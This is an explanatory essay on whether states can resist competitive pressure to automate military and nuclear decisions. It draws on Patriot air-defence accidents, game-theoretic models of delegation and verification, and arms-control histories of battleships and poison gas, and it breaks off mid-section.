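# When states resist competitive pressure to automate military and strategic decisions

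## What it means for a state to hold back from automating decisions

Military automation is the use of machines to do work that soldiers, commanders or political leaders once did themselves, from watching a radar screen to choosing what to fire at. It predates the current wave of artificial intelligence. In the early 1970s the United States briefly deployed Safeguard, a ballistic missile defence system whose computer ran most of the engagement once a person had authorised it. AI has widened the range of work machines can do to include sorting intelligence and drafting options for commanders.

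States automate military decisions partly in response to their rivals. A government that expects a rival's forces to react within seconds has a reason to speed up its own, even if it would prefer that both sides left such decisions to people. But states do not always give in to competitive pressure. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) calls arms control the exception among states, but also finds that some governments refrained from using certain weapons even at the height of total war. Whether governments could show similar restraint in automating decisions depends first on what counts as holding back.

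### Restraint and its lookalikes

Restraint is a state's choice not to build, field or use a technology that it could have and that would give it some military advantage. It need not take the form of a treaty or an outright ban. Scharre and Lamberth also count tacit understandings and limits on numbers, deployment or use. Restraint can be temporary, since some limits hold for years and then collapse when the technology or the politics change.

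Many technologies go unused for reasons other than restraint. Sometimes nobody is interested. Matthijs Maas notes in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people wove cloth for about five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, although no ruler had forbidden it. Sometimes a state lacks the means. For example, a government without missiles has no launch decision to automate. A military may also only be waiting until the technology works, or until it needs the technology badly enough to accept its faults.

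The US Army's Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles, is an example of delay. Its designers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley 2017) describes how the Army came to use this mode, drawing on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army psychologist. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode because early studies had found the software "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army switched the mode on during the 1991 Gulf War because crews could not engage Iraqi Scud missiles by hand in the time available. Its objection had been about performance, and it set that objection aside once the need was pressing, although an outsider in the late 1980s might have taken the delay for restraint.

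A case counts as restraint if the technology offered a real advantage, someone in the state wanted it, and the state refused it for a reason other than expense or technical failure. Edward Teller wanted to build a ten-gigaton nuclear weapon, some 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the first condition is doubtful because it is hard to name a military purpose that smaller bombs would not have served. Nuclear-powered aircraft are a mixed case, since Maas attributes their abandonment to both risk and cost. Mixed motives are common, and they make a case weaker evidence but still useful.

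The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases of this kind but uses a stricter test. It looks for actors who gave up substantial value out of concern for harms that would not fall directly on themselves. That would exclude a government that keeps people in charge of its missiles because it fears an accidental war. The broader test includes such a government, with good reason. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of enemy reprisal, rather than international condemnation, restrains militaries in the heat of war.

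A state's motives for holding back are hard to establish afterwards. Maas argues that people underestimate how often states have held back, because weapons that were never built are little remembered and because observers tend to assume that a state that declined a technology thought it wouldn't work. This is a fair warning, but observers can also make the opposite mistake, since a government that dropped a failing programme has a strong incentive to say it did so on principle. Officials' arguments at the time are therefore better evidence of their motives than their later accounts.

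### What a state can delegate

Delegation means letting a machine make, or in practice settle, a decision that a person made before. A commander who accepts every recommendation without any means of checking it has delegated the decision, regardless of who is responsible under the regulations.

States can delegate decisions to machines at three levels, and the arguments differ for each. The gravest is the launch of nuclear weapons. This decision is part of nuclear command and control, which comprises the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union partly automated this process with a system called Perimeter. A launch decision may never arise, which makes it harder to automate. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that there is thankfully little real-world data on nuclear war with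 which to train a machine.

In conventional war, forces constantly decide which targets to attack. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant definition and notes that it covers mundane systems that have existed for decades. According to an article in Lawfare, the US directive on such weapons does not ban any specific type but requires an extra review for some of them.

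It is not always clear whether a person or a weapon chose the target. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, the commander chose those targets only in a loose sense.

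The remaining level is advice to commanders and leaders. A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments, which a person then accepts or rejects. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, a 2026 Department of War press release, describes AI agents that continuously scan US intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department states that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets. Other uses are less directly tied to strikes. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has examined how such software might help to resupply artillery units with ammunition and shorten the 72-hour cycle in which the US military plans its daily air sorties. In all these cases a person keeps formal authority, and decisions are in practice delegated to the software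 only if that person stops checking its proposals.

A state can hold back from automating some military decisions while pressing ahead with others. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* records that the United States reaffirmed in May 2026 that a human would take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons. The same government launched Agent Network to speed up conventional targeting.

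### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers describe the human role in terms of a "loop", the cycle in which a system detects something, assesses it and acts. A person is in the loop if each action requires their approval, and on the loop if the system acts without approval but they can stop it. People are out of the loop if they take no part once the system is on. The Patriot air defence system allows the first two arrangements. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. If the operator could not halt it in automatic mode, the crew would be out of the loop.

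These terms describe what a person is allowed to do, but they are a much weaker guide to whether the person can do it well, as two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq showed.

In the first accident, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both of its crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes how it happened. Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it coming directly at the battery. The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, most likely because of a power failure that its crew could not see. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. They had been trained to engage early and trust the system, and they lacked a full picture of the airspace because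 their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. They made the decision to fire themselves and followed the rules, but almost everything they knew came from the system they were meant to be checking. Had they waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

Commanders responded by adding a human step. According to Hawley, units kept Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had checked again. Then radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, that order led to a launch. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist, found a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it.

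Hawley concludes that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is, in effect, fully automated. Hawley also doubts that better training would entirely solve the problem, because people struggle to stay alert through long uneventful stretches and then intervene correctly within a minute. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that the problem began earlier, when the Army and its contractors developed Patriot's software with too little input from the soldiers who would use it, and that by the time operators could point out hazards, it was too late and too costly to redesign the system.

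The disagreement matters for any rule that requires human approval. If the main problem is the limits of human attention, such a rule offers little protection when decisions take seconds, but if the main problem is design, a better system could give the operator real control. The British inquiry partly supports both views. The crew had only a minute to respond to the apparent threat, but the computer's very broad criteria for identifying missiles could have been tightened and the radios delivered sooner.

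The same concern now extends to software that only gives advice. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing that an approval button does not in itself demonstrate control. The person pressing it may not have enough information or time, or may be unable to challenge the recommendation. Automation bias makes this worse, because people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgment or other evidence should raise doubt.

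### Why states feel pressure to automate

The most familiar pressure to automate is speed. Hawley considers engagements with ballistic missiles too complex and too brief for direct human control, which is why Patriot's automatic mode came into use. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a similar argument from some strategists about nuclear forces, that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders so little time to respond that the United States may need an automated response. But AI might also give leaders more time to think by improving early warning, the radars and satellites that report an attack before it lands.

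A second pressure to automate is the risk of losing communications. If an enemy jams the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, the drone is useless unless it can operate on its own. A former Pentagon official, writing in War on the Rocks, cites electronic warfare in Ukraine as one reason AI-enabled weapons have become necessary. In a nuclear war, a state's leaders could lose contact with their missiles.

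The number of missiles or systems that people must handle at once also matters. Hawley gives a long list of warnings but accepts a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which so many missiles arrive at once that operators cannot keep up. A crew that insists on supervising every shot can then become the weak point. Attackers face a similar problem when one person has to oversee many systems, and Mysyshyn questioned whether anyone in that position could spot a wrong recommendation in time to prevent harm.

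The last source of pressure is the wish to make deterrent threats believable. A state deters an attack by threatening a response that would leave the attacker worse off. Nuclear powers rely on second-strike forces, which are weapons that would survive an enemy's first strike and could retaliate. If both sides have them, neither can attack without risking its own destruction. But this also makes many nuclear threats hard to believe, particularly threats over anything less than national survival, because a leader who carried one out would invite retaliation.

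Schwartz and Horowitz compare the situation to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Leaders can approximate this by making public threats or giving launch authority to junior officers, but a person must still choose to fire. A computer will not hesitate over the consequences unless someone has programmed it to. Automation does not remove human choice altogether, since people must still design the system and turn it on, and may be able to override it. Schwartz and Horowitz found only partial support for the idea in their survey experiments, and they do not recommend that any state act on it.

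A government that wants an irrevocable threat automates in order to remove the human veto. A military with one of the other motives, such as worry about speed, jamming or numbers, may regard the loss of human control as a drawback and might keep a veto if it could make one work.

### Five conditions that could produce restraint

Scharre and Lamberth regard limited military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control. A government gives up a weapon more easily when it loses little by doing so. The weapon must still have some value, or there would be no pressure to resist. Scharre and Lamberth also caution against assuming that states can only ban useless weapons.

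*Domestic politics* can produce restraint when legislators, voters, officials or rival branches of the armed forces block a technology that others in the same state want. They need not be acting on principle. Maas, for example, lists bureaucratic and political infighting among the reasons India's nuclear weapons programme was delayed.

*Verification*, or checking whether the other party is keeping an agreement, could allow a state to hold back without fearing that its rival is cheating. But an inspection that reassures a rival may also expose weaknesses. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) summarises work by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who find that arms control is most likely to succeed when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology is not closely integrated into the rest of the economy and armed forces. AI in general meets neither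 condition well.

*Norms* are shared expectations about what states may do, and states that break them face consequences. They could restrain a government that would gain militarily from automation if its leaders fear sanctions, isolation or a guilty conscience. The best-known example is the nuclear taboo, the expectation that no state will use nuclear weapons, although scholars disagree about how strong it is.

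Finally, *alliances* could reduce a state's need for its own dangerous capability. The clearest example is a nuclear guarantee, in which one state promises to defend another with its nuclear weapons. The promise has to be believable, and Charles de Gaulle doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris. An alliance can therefore relieve the pressure on the protected state while giving its protector another reason to seek threats that no one can call off, since these make the promise more believable.

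## What game theory says about when restraint can last

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models leave out much of what makes real decisions hard, but they can show which combinations of danger, advantage and trust would let two rival states both keep people in charge of military decisions, and which would drive both to automate them.

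### A model of two rivals

Suppose two states must each decide whether to keep human control over a type of military decision or delegate it to machines. If only one delegates, it gains g because its forces react faster, and its rival loses l. If both delegate, these effects cancel out. Delegation also endangers everyone, since a machine might mistake an exercise for an attack and start a war that neither government wanted. Each state that delegates therefore imposes an expected harm, c, on both sides, equal to the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do.

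If both states keep human control, each receives 0. If only one delegates, it receives g − c and the other receives −l − c. If both delegate, each receives −2c. This example sets g to 4 and l to 6, so that falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. These numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends on how they compare with c.

| | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep human control | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
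| One delegates: payoff to that state | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| One delegates: payoff to its rival | −8 | −11 | −13 |
| Both delegate | −4 each | −10 each | −14 each |

When c is 2, a state does better by delegating, no matter what its rival does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if the rival keeps human control, and −4 instead of −8 if the rival delegates. Both states therefore delegate and get −4 each, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if they both kept human control. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

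When c is 5, each state does best by matching its rival. Keeping human control yields 0 rather than −1 if the rival also keeps it, but −11 rather than −10 if the rival delegates. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. If p is the probability that the rival keeps human control, keeping control yields −11(1 − p) on average and delegating yields −p − 10(1 − p). The two are equal when p is 0.5, so keeping control is the better choice if the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same.

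When c is 7, a state does best by keeping control of its decisions, whatever its rival does, so restraint doesn't depend on a treaty or trust. The state gets 0 instead of −3 if the rival also keeps control, and −13 instead of −14 if the rival delegates.

Which of these games the states face depends on how c compares with g and l. A state whose rival holds back will delegate if g is greater than c, and a state whose rival delegates will follow if l is greater than c. Several of the conditions for restraint could work by keeping g or l low. If delegation has limited military value, both are small. A norm could lower the payoff from delegating alone. If sanctions lowered a lone delegator's payoff by 3 in the c = 2 game, the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game, although each state would need to be 80% sure that the other would hold back. An alliance could reduce the harm from falling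 behind. In the c = 5 game, cutting l from 6 to 4 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival does.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, found similar games when they modelled two states that could race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant fields. They assumed that racing carried a 15% risk of catastrophe and asked how bad a catastrophe would have to seem before states preferred to pause. Both states race if they expect the damage to be low, and both pause if they expect it to be high. In between, they pause only if they trust each other. The pressure to race is greatest when the two are almost evenly matched.

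Their model also has an outcome in which the leading state pauses and the lagging one races. The same can happen with delegation. At c = 5, a strong state with g and l of 4 would keep human control even if its rival delegated, while a weak state with g and l of 6 would delegate regardless. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

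Whether the danger of a race leads states to hold back depends on which outcomes it makes worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and being left behind 0. To reflect the risks of a race, they lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1. That change alone makes the likely outcome worse but leaves racing as each side's best choice, because 4 is still more than 3 and 1 is still more than 0. In the delegation model, a higher accident cost does change the best choice, because it also lowers the payoff from delegating alone.

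Leaders act on what they believe c to be. If one government believes c is 2 and the other believes it is 5, the first will delegate whatever the other does, and the second will also delegate if it knows this.

### When cheating takes time to discover

Restraint looks hopeless in the c = 2 game if the states play it only once. But rivals deal with each other for decades, so a state that cheats now can expect a response later. Suppose the two states play the game repeatedly and agree to keep human control. Either can cheat by delegating in secret. If one does, the other finds out after n rounds and delegates permanently, and the cheater then has no reason to stop.

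A cheater receives 2 in each round before discovery and −4 in each round afterwards, while a state that keeps the agreement receives 0 throughout. Which is better depends on the discount factor, δ, the weight a state gives to the next round relative to the current one. A government with a discount factor of 0.9 values a payoff in the next round at 90% of the same payoff now. Over all rounds, cheating is worth

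2(1 − δⁿ)/(1 − δ) − 4δⁿ/(1 − δ).

A state gains nothing by cheating if this is zero or less, so restraint holds if δⁿ ≥ 1/3. The discount factor must be at least 0.33 if discovery takes one round and at least 0.76 if it takes four. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 would keep the agreement if discovery took ten rounds but not if it took eleven.

This shows only that restraint can last. If each state expects the other to delegate, both will delegate from the start. The victim's loss l does not appear in the formula because it doesn't affect whether a state gains by cheating. But it does affect whether a state would risk an agreement. In every round that a cheater goes undetected, its victim gets −8, compared with −4 if both had openly delegated.

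The result also assumes that the victim can still respond. If a cheater wins a war before the victim discovers the cheating, it faces no later punishment. Suppose a cheater has probability q of winning before discovery and, if it wins, keeps receiving 2 per round. Restraint then holds only if (1 − q)δⁿ ≥ 1/3. If q is one half and discovery takes four rounds, the required discount factor rises from 0.76 to 0.90. If q is greater than two thirds, restraint fails however patient the states are.

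Inspectors have to find cheating before it becomes decisive. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) makes this point about a possible US-China agreement to declare large AI training runs. If monitors detect a banned run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, their report comes too late to serve as a warning.

Delay causes a different problem for rivals that are already racing and would like to stop. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Racing to Ruin*, though they suggest that the players could also be states. Each firm profits from advancing its technology, but the further the leader goes, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a certain point, because each knows that its rival will then stop too. If each finds out only after a delay, a firm that stops falls behind while its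 unsuspecting rival keeps racing, so the danger continues. When detection is slow enough, one possible outcome is that neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

Faster detection can also make matters worse. Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that are unsure whether their rival would ever stop. If trust is low, the race always ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, faster detection can lead each firm to wait for the other to stop first, which eliminates an outcome in which both stop at once. Even faster detection restores that outcome. These results apply only partly to military delegation, because in the model stopping is permanent and the danger comes from developing the technology. A state can switch an automated system back on, and much of the risk comes from using it.

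### Why inspections can be unacceptable

Inspections are the obvious way to detect cheating faster. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states so seldom agree to them. Arming is expensive for both sides, and an inspector with enough access could catch any cheating immediately, so rivals should be able to reach a deal that leaves both better off.

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring reveals information about a state's weaknesses as well as whether it is cheating. In their model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. A deal has to meet two requirements. The monitor must be likely enough to detect cheating that cheating is not worthwhile, but it must not learn so much about the other side's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. Agreement is possible only if some level of access meets both requirements. Without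 the second requirement, some deal would always be available, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, they show that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

States can avoid the conflict between verifying an agreement and protecting military secrets if their own spies and satellites are good enough to detect violations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because a battleship took years to build and was almost impossible to hide. They reached no such agreement on armies and aircraft, since factories could quickly switch from civilian to military planes and only inspectors could have told the difference. Britain resisted inspections partly because it did not want others to find out that its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low.

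After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors in Iraq wanted access to the security office that concealed the country's weapons programmes. The same office protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that it had something to hide.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the conflict between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which were mobile and hard for satellites to track. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed limiting intrusive inspections to one production plant, where a sensor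 would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

These cases are good evidence that governments worry about what inspectors might learn, but weaker evidence that this worry decided the outcome. For instance, Coe and Vaynman claim that without this worry, the United States would have been satisfied about Iraq's weapons and the 2003 war would not have happened. That is a lot to infer, because the US government was already backing attempts to remove Iraq's leader.

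How much an inspection reveals depends partly on the technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain this in *Dual Use Deception* with the two tests mentioned earlier, distinguishability and integration. If military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need more access to detect cheating. If the technology is also widely used, that access exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control.

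They tested this on 24 military technologies, dividing some into periods as the technology changed. Intercontinental missiles became easier to limit in the 1970s, when the superpowers put them in underground silos that looked quite unlike civilian launch sites. Nuclear plants can serve civilian and military purposes, but they are isolated from most other industries and forces, so states could let inspectors in without revealing much else. Satellites became harder to limit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both superpowers were using satellites for more and more military and civilian tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that it was impossible to verify a comprehensive ban and that the necessary disclosures could create an unacceptable risk.

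Five cases fell in the dead zone: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and satellites since 1970. States reached an agreement on only one of these, biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. This supports the theory, but five cases is a small number, and only two cases fell in the most favourable category. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that political relations also affected the results.

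They expect military AI to fall in the dead zone, because the signs of its purpose are hidden in software and the same methods will be used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Delegation may be even harder to inspect than their argument suggests. An inspector of a Patriot battery would have to distinguish one military use from another, since the same equipment can either wait for an operator's approval or fire automatically. Finding the automatic mode switched off today would not show whether the crew would use it in a war. Such a system is well suited to breakout, in which a state that has been observing a limit fields the banned capability before others can respond.

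Researchers are developing technical ways to monitor AI that would reveal less. Vaynman and Volpe suggest another approach, which is to limit how states use such technologies instead of what they possess. A rule that a person must approve every launch would be such a limit. Rivals would not need to inspect every computer, but they might learn of a violation only after the damage was done. Late detection could be tolerable for minor incidents, where the victim can still retaliate, but the rule would offer little protection against a first strike that decides a war.

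### What rivals learn about each other

Through monitoring, states also learn how close the competition is, which can make them more or less careful. *Racing to the precipice* (2016), an early treatment by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams competing to build AI. Each team chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed, so a less capable team can overtake a better one by taking more risks. As Roussel and colleagues summarise the result, competitive pressure makes a catastrophe more likely, and so does knowing too much about a rival's progress. A team that knows it is only slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners. But the teams choose only once, as Fudenberg and Koh point out, so none can observe a rival's choice and respond to it.

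Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, apply a similar model to states introducing a powerful but dangerous military technology. They find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but have more reason to take risks when they learn that they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of winning. If so, the pressure to accept unsafe automation should be greatest where a few seconds could decide the outcome, as in missile defence, and weaker in a long land campaign.

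States that are behind do not always take the greatest risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile to the leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A weak nuclear power that fears for its survival is in a different position and might still automate its forces.

A leading state may also be able to offer its rival something in return for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. The pact needs no outside enforcement, because both sides do better by keeping it. In the delegation model, the shared discoveries would add to the payoff for restraint. If each round of human control gave a state more than the 2 it could gain by delegating alone, it would have no incentive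 to cheat. But a state with a military lead might be reluctant to share anything valuable with the rival it fears most.

### The value of giving up control

In these models, delegation helps a state by improving its chances in a competition. But a state might benefit from giving up control even if a machine were no better than a person at anything. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that someone in a conflict can gain an advantage by visibly removing their own freedom to choose.

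This is the reasoning behind the automated nuclear threats described earlier. A machine that nobody can stop protects a state by preventing its leader from doing what would seem best at the last moment.

A machine that retaliates automatically deters a rival only if the rival knows about it and believes that nobody can switch it off. The machine must also be able to distinguish a real attack from a false alarm. If it reduces the yearly chance of nuclear war by one percentage point but adds two points through accidents, the state has made itself less safe. Survey experiments have since tested how legislators and members of the public respond to automated threats.

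In the worked model, committing first helps a state if its rival would then prefer to hold back. Suppose one state visibly and irrevocably delegates before its rival decides. In the assurance game with c = 5, the rival delegates too, and both get −10. But if g is 6, l is 4 and c is 5, the rival gets −9 by holding back and −10 by following, so it holds back, and the state that committed first gets 1. These payoffs form a game of chicken, like the contest between drivers described earlier. If both states commit before either sees what the other has done, neither can back down and both get −10.

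Schelling also wrote about threats that leave something to chance. A leader may not need to make retaliation certain, because starting a process that might get out of hand can be enough. Each side then uses the danger of an accident as pressure, accepting more shared risk in the hope that the other will give way first. The idea that more harmful potential accidents favour restraint therefore has an important exception when governments want to exploit the risk rather than avoid it.

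A state can also commit itself to keeping human control. In the assurance game, a believable commitment would lead a rival to do the same, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the rival would take advantage of it. Rendall and colleagues mention that very capable AI might let countries make binding commitments, which they could use to cooperate or to coerce others. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that expects powerful AI to give it a decisive advantage and wants to convince its rival that it would not abuse that advantage. If it fails, the rival may attack before the state gains the advantage. Older signalling models instead look at how states prove that they are willing to fight.

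Even states that both want restraint may disagree about its terms. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* credits Schelling with identifying this conflict between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best deal. For example, a rule on human control could cover only nuclear launches, or it could also cover missile defence. A state that relied heavily on automated defences would prefer the narrower rule. The worked model leaves out this disagreement because it includes only one form of restraint.

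### The objection that states are not single actors

A common objection to all these models is that they treat a state as one person weighing gains and losses. Real decisions involve political leaders, legislators, armed services and contractors, who stand to gain and lose different things. An air force may gain funding and prestige from an automated system, while the whole population bears the risk of an accidental war. If the harm to the country from an accident is 5 but the officials in charge count only 2 of it, they will delegate regardless of what the rival does. A leader who expects to leave office soon may also care little about retaliation years away.

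One reply is to let the payoffs represent the decision-maker's interests. The mathematics still applies, and domestic politics can change the payoffs, for instance when a legislature forces an air force to take into account the full harm from accidents. But this makes the models harder to test, because an analyst who does not know in advance who will decide, or what they want, can explain almost any outcome afterwards by choosing suitable payoffs.

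Coe and Vaynman offer a stronger reply, arguing that domestic disputes over arms control are difficult only because monitoring is usually so risky. Hawks on one side demand enough access to rule out cheating, and the other side refuses because of what inspectors might learn. If monitoring were safe, the hawks would have less to object to. This is plausible for opponents who worry about cheating, but it doesn't address those who want the weapon for its own sake or whose careers depend on it.

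Their own account of the 1980s missile negotiations also suggests that domestic politics has a larger role. The Soviet military had long resisted inspections on security grounds. Political leaders accepted inspections after they came to believe that the armed forces were mostly trying to hide bureaucratic excess and incompetence. The risk of exposure had seemed severe partly because the military was assessing it.

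Divisions within a state can also help an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that successful agreements have often served several aims at once when people disagreed about what arms control was for. Some supporters of the 1972 missile-defence treaty, for example, wanted disarmament, while others wanted stability or military advantage. A government might likewise agree to keep people in charge of nuclear launches because some officials fear accidents and others think the rule would constrain a rival more than their own state.

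But opponents can use the same divisions to block a deal. Daley describes how, in early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept rather than a scientific requirement. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required intrusive inspection. Daley expects similar disputes over AI, with opponents treating every imaginable way of cheating as proof that an agreement cannot work.

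Vaynman and Volpe suggest that domestic politics could matter most when a technology is easy to monitor, and much less when detection and disclosure problems are severe enough to prevent a deal anyway. Daley's argument implies the opposite, because opponents can exploit the greater uncertainty around a technology that is hard to monitor.

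## Case histories of weapons that states limited or gave up

Game theory can show which conditions would let restraint last, but not whether governments ever meet them. The history of arms control provides some evidence on that question. During the twentieth century, states limited or gave up several weapons that some of their own officers and officials wanted. The limits that later collapsed are often the most informative, because they show which condition the restraint had depended on.

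### Battleships

After the First World War, navies measured their strength in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build more because admirals expected the fleet with more heavy guns to win a decisive battle.

Politicians in both the United States and Japan worried about the cost of a naval race. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah introduced a resolution calling for talks with Britain and Japan on reducing naval spending. The resolution was popular, Congress passed it overwhelmingly, and President Harding had little choice but to invite the other powers to Washington. Moderate politicians in Japan also feared the expense. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw a military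 benefit as well, reasoning that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink a fleet that threatened Japanese interests.

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty limiting the total tonnage of each country's capital ships. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, the limits were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons. Japan had asked for 70% of the American total, and the US Navy had wanted to allow Japan only 50%. Japan settled for 60%, partly because the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific.

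The limits were also part of a wider political settlement. *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (Teaching American History, 1922), an American document, says the aim was to adopt better policies in the Far East, which would make war in the Pacific less likely and so permit a general limit on arms. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) also treats alliance politics and naval limits as inseparable in the negotiations. A companion treaty ended Britain's alliance with Japan, which had worried American planners because they might have had to fight both navies at once. The naval treaty may therefore have resulted from improving relations as much as it caused them.

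Domestic politics had led the governments to negotiate, and they needed no inspectors because battleships were easy to see. Only the politics later changed. In 1930 the three largest naval powers extended the ratios to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese naval officers had resented the 1922 ratio from the start, and they bitterly opposed the new treaty. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had pushed it through, and in 1932 young naval officers murdered another prime minister. Japan gave notice at the end of 1934 that it would leave the 1922 treaty. In the talks of 1935 and 1936 it refused anything less than equality with Britain and the United States, and in 1938 it declined to give assurances about the size of its new battleships, as the encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty* recounts.

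The naval treaty system ended because Japan left openly, after giving the notice that the treaty required, and not because of cheating. Japan's rivals were not greatly alarmed, because they were confident of winning a naval race. The historian Stephen Pelz later judged that this was the start of a race that ended at Pearl Harbor, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the failed talks. Outside observation also had limits. Japan built its largest battleships behind screens, and American intelligence knew that they existed but underestimated their size and guns for years.

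### Poison gas

The delegates in Washington also agreed to prohibit poison gas, which had caused more than a million casualties in the First World War. That agreement never took effect, but its wording became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The protocol banned the use of gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Many governments joined on the condition that they could retaliate in kind.

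In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald trace the ban on gas weapons to a series of accidents. In 1899, the Hague peace conference banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No such shells existed yet, and the delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the army departments responsible for gas exaggerated its dangers to win tariffs and protect their budgets. Their warnings frightened the public and strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington conference, a committee of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute prohibition anyway, and other delegates went along because it seemed only to repeat earlier promises.

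The main European combatants entered the Second World War with stocks of poison gas or the means to make it, but did not use it in battle on any significant scale, although Nazi Germany murdered people with gas in its extermination camps. In 1940 Britain prepared to use mustard gas on its own beaches if Germany invaded. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked the British military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany, and they advised against them. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies possessed.

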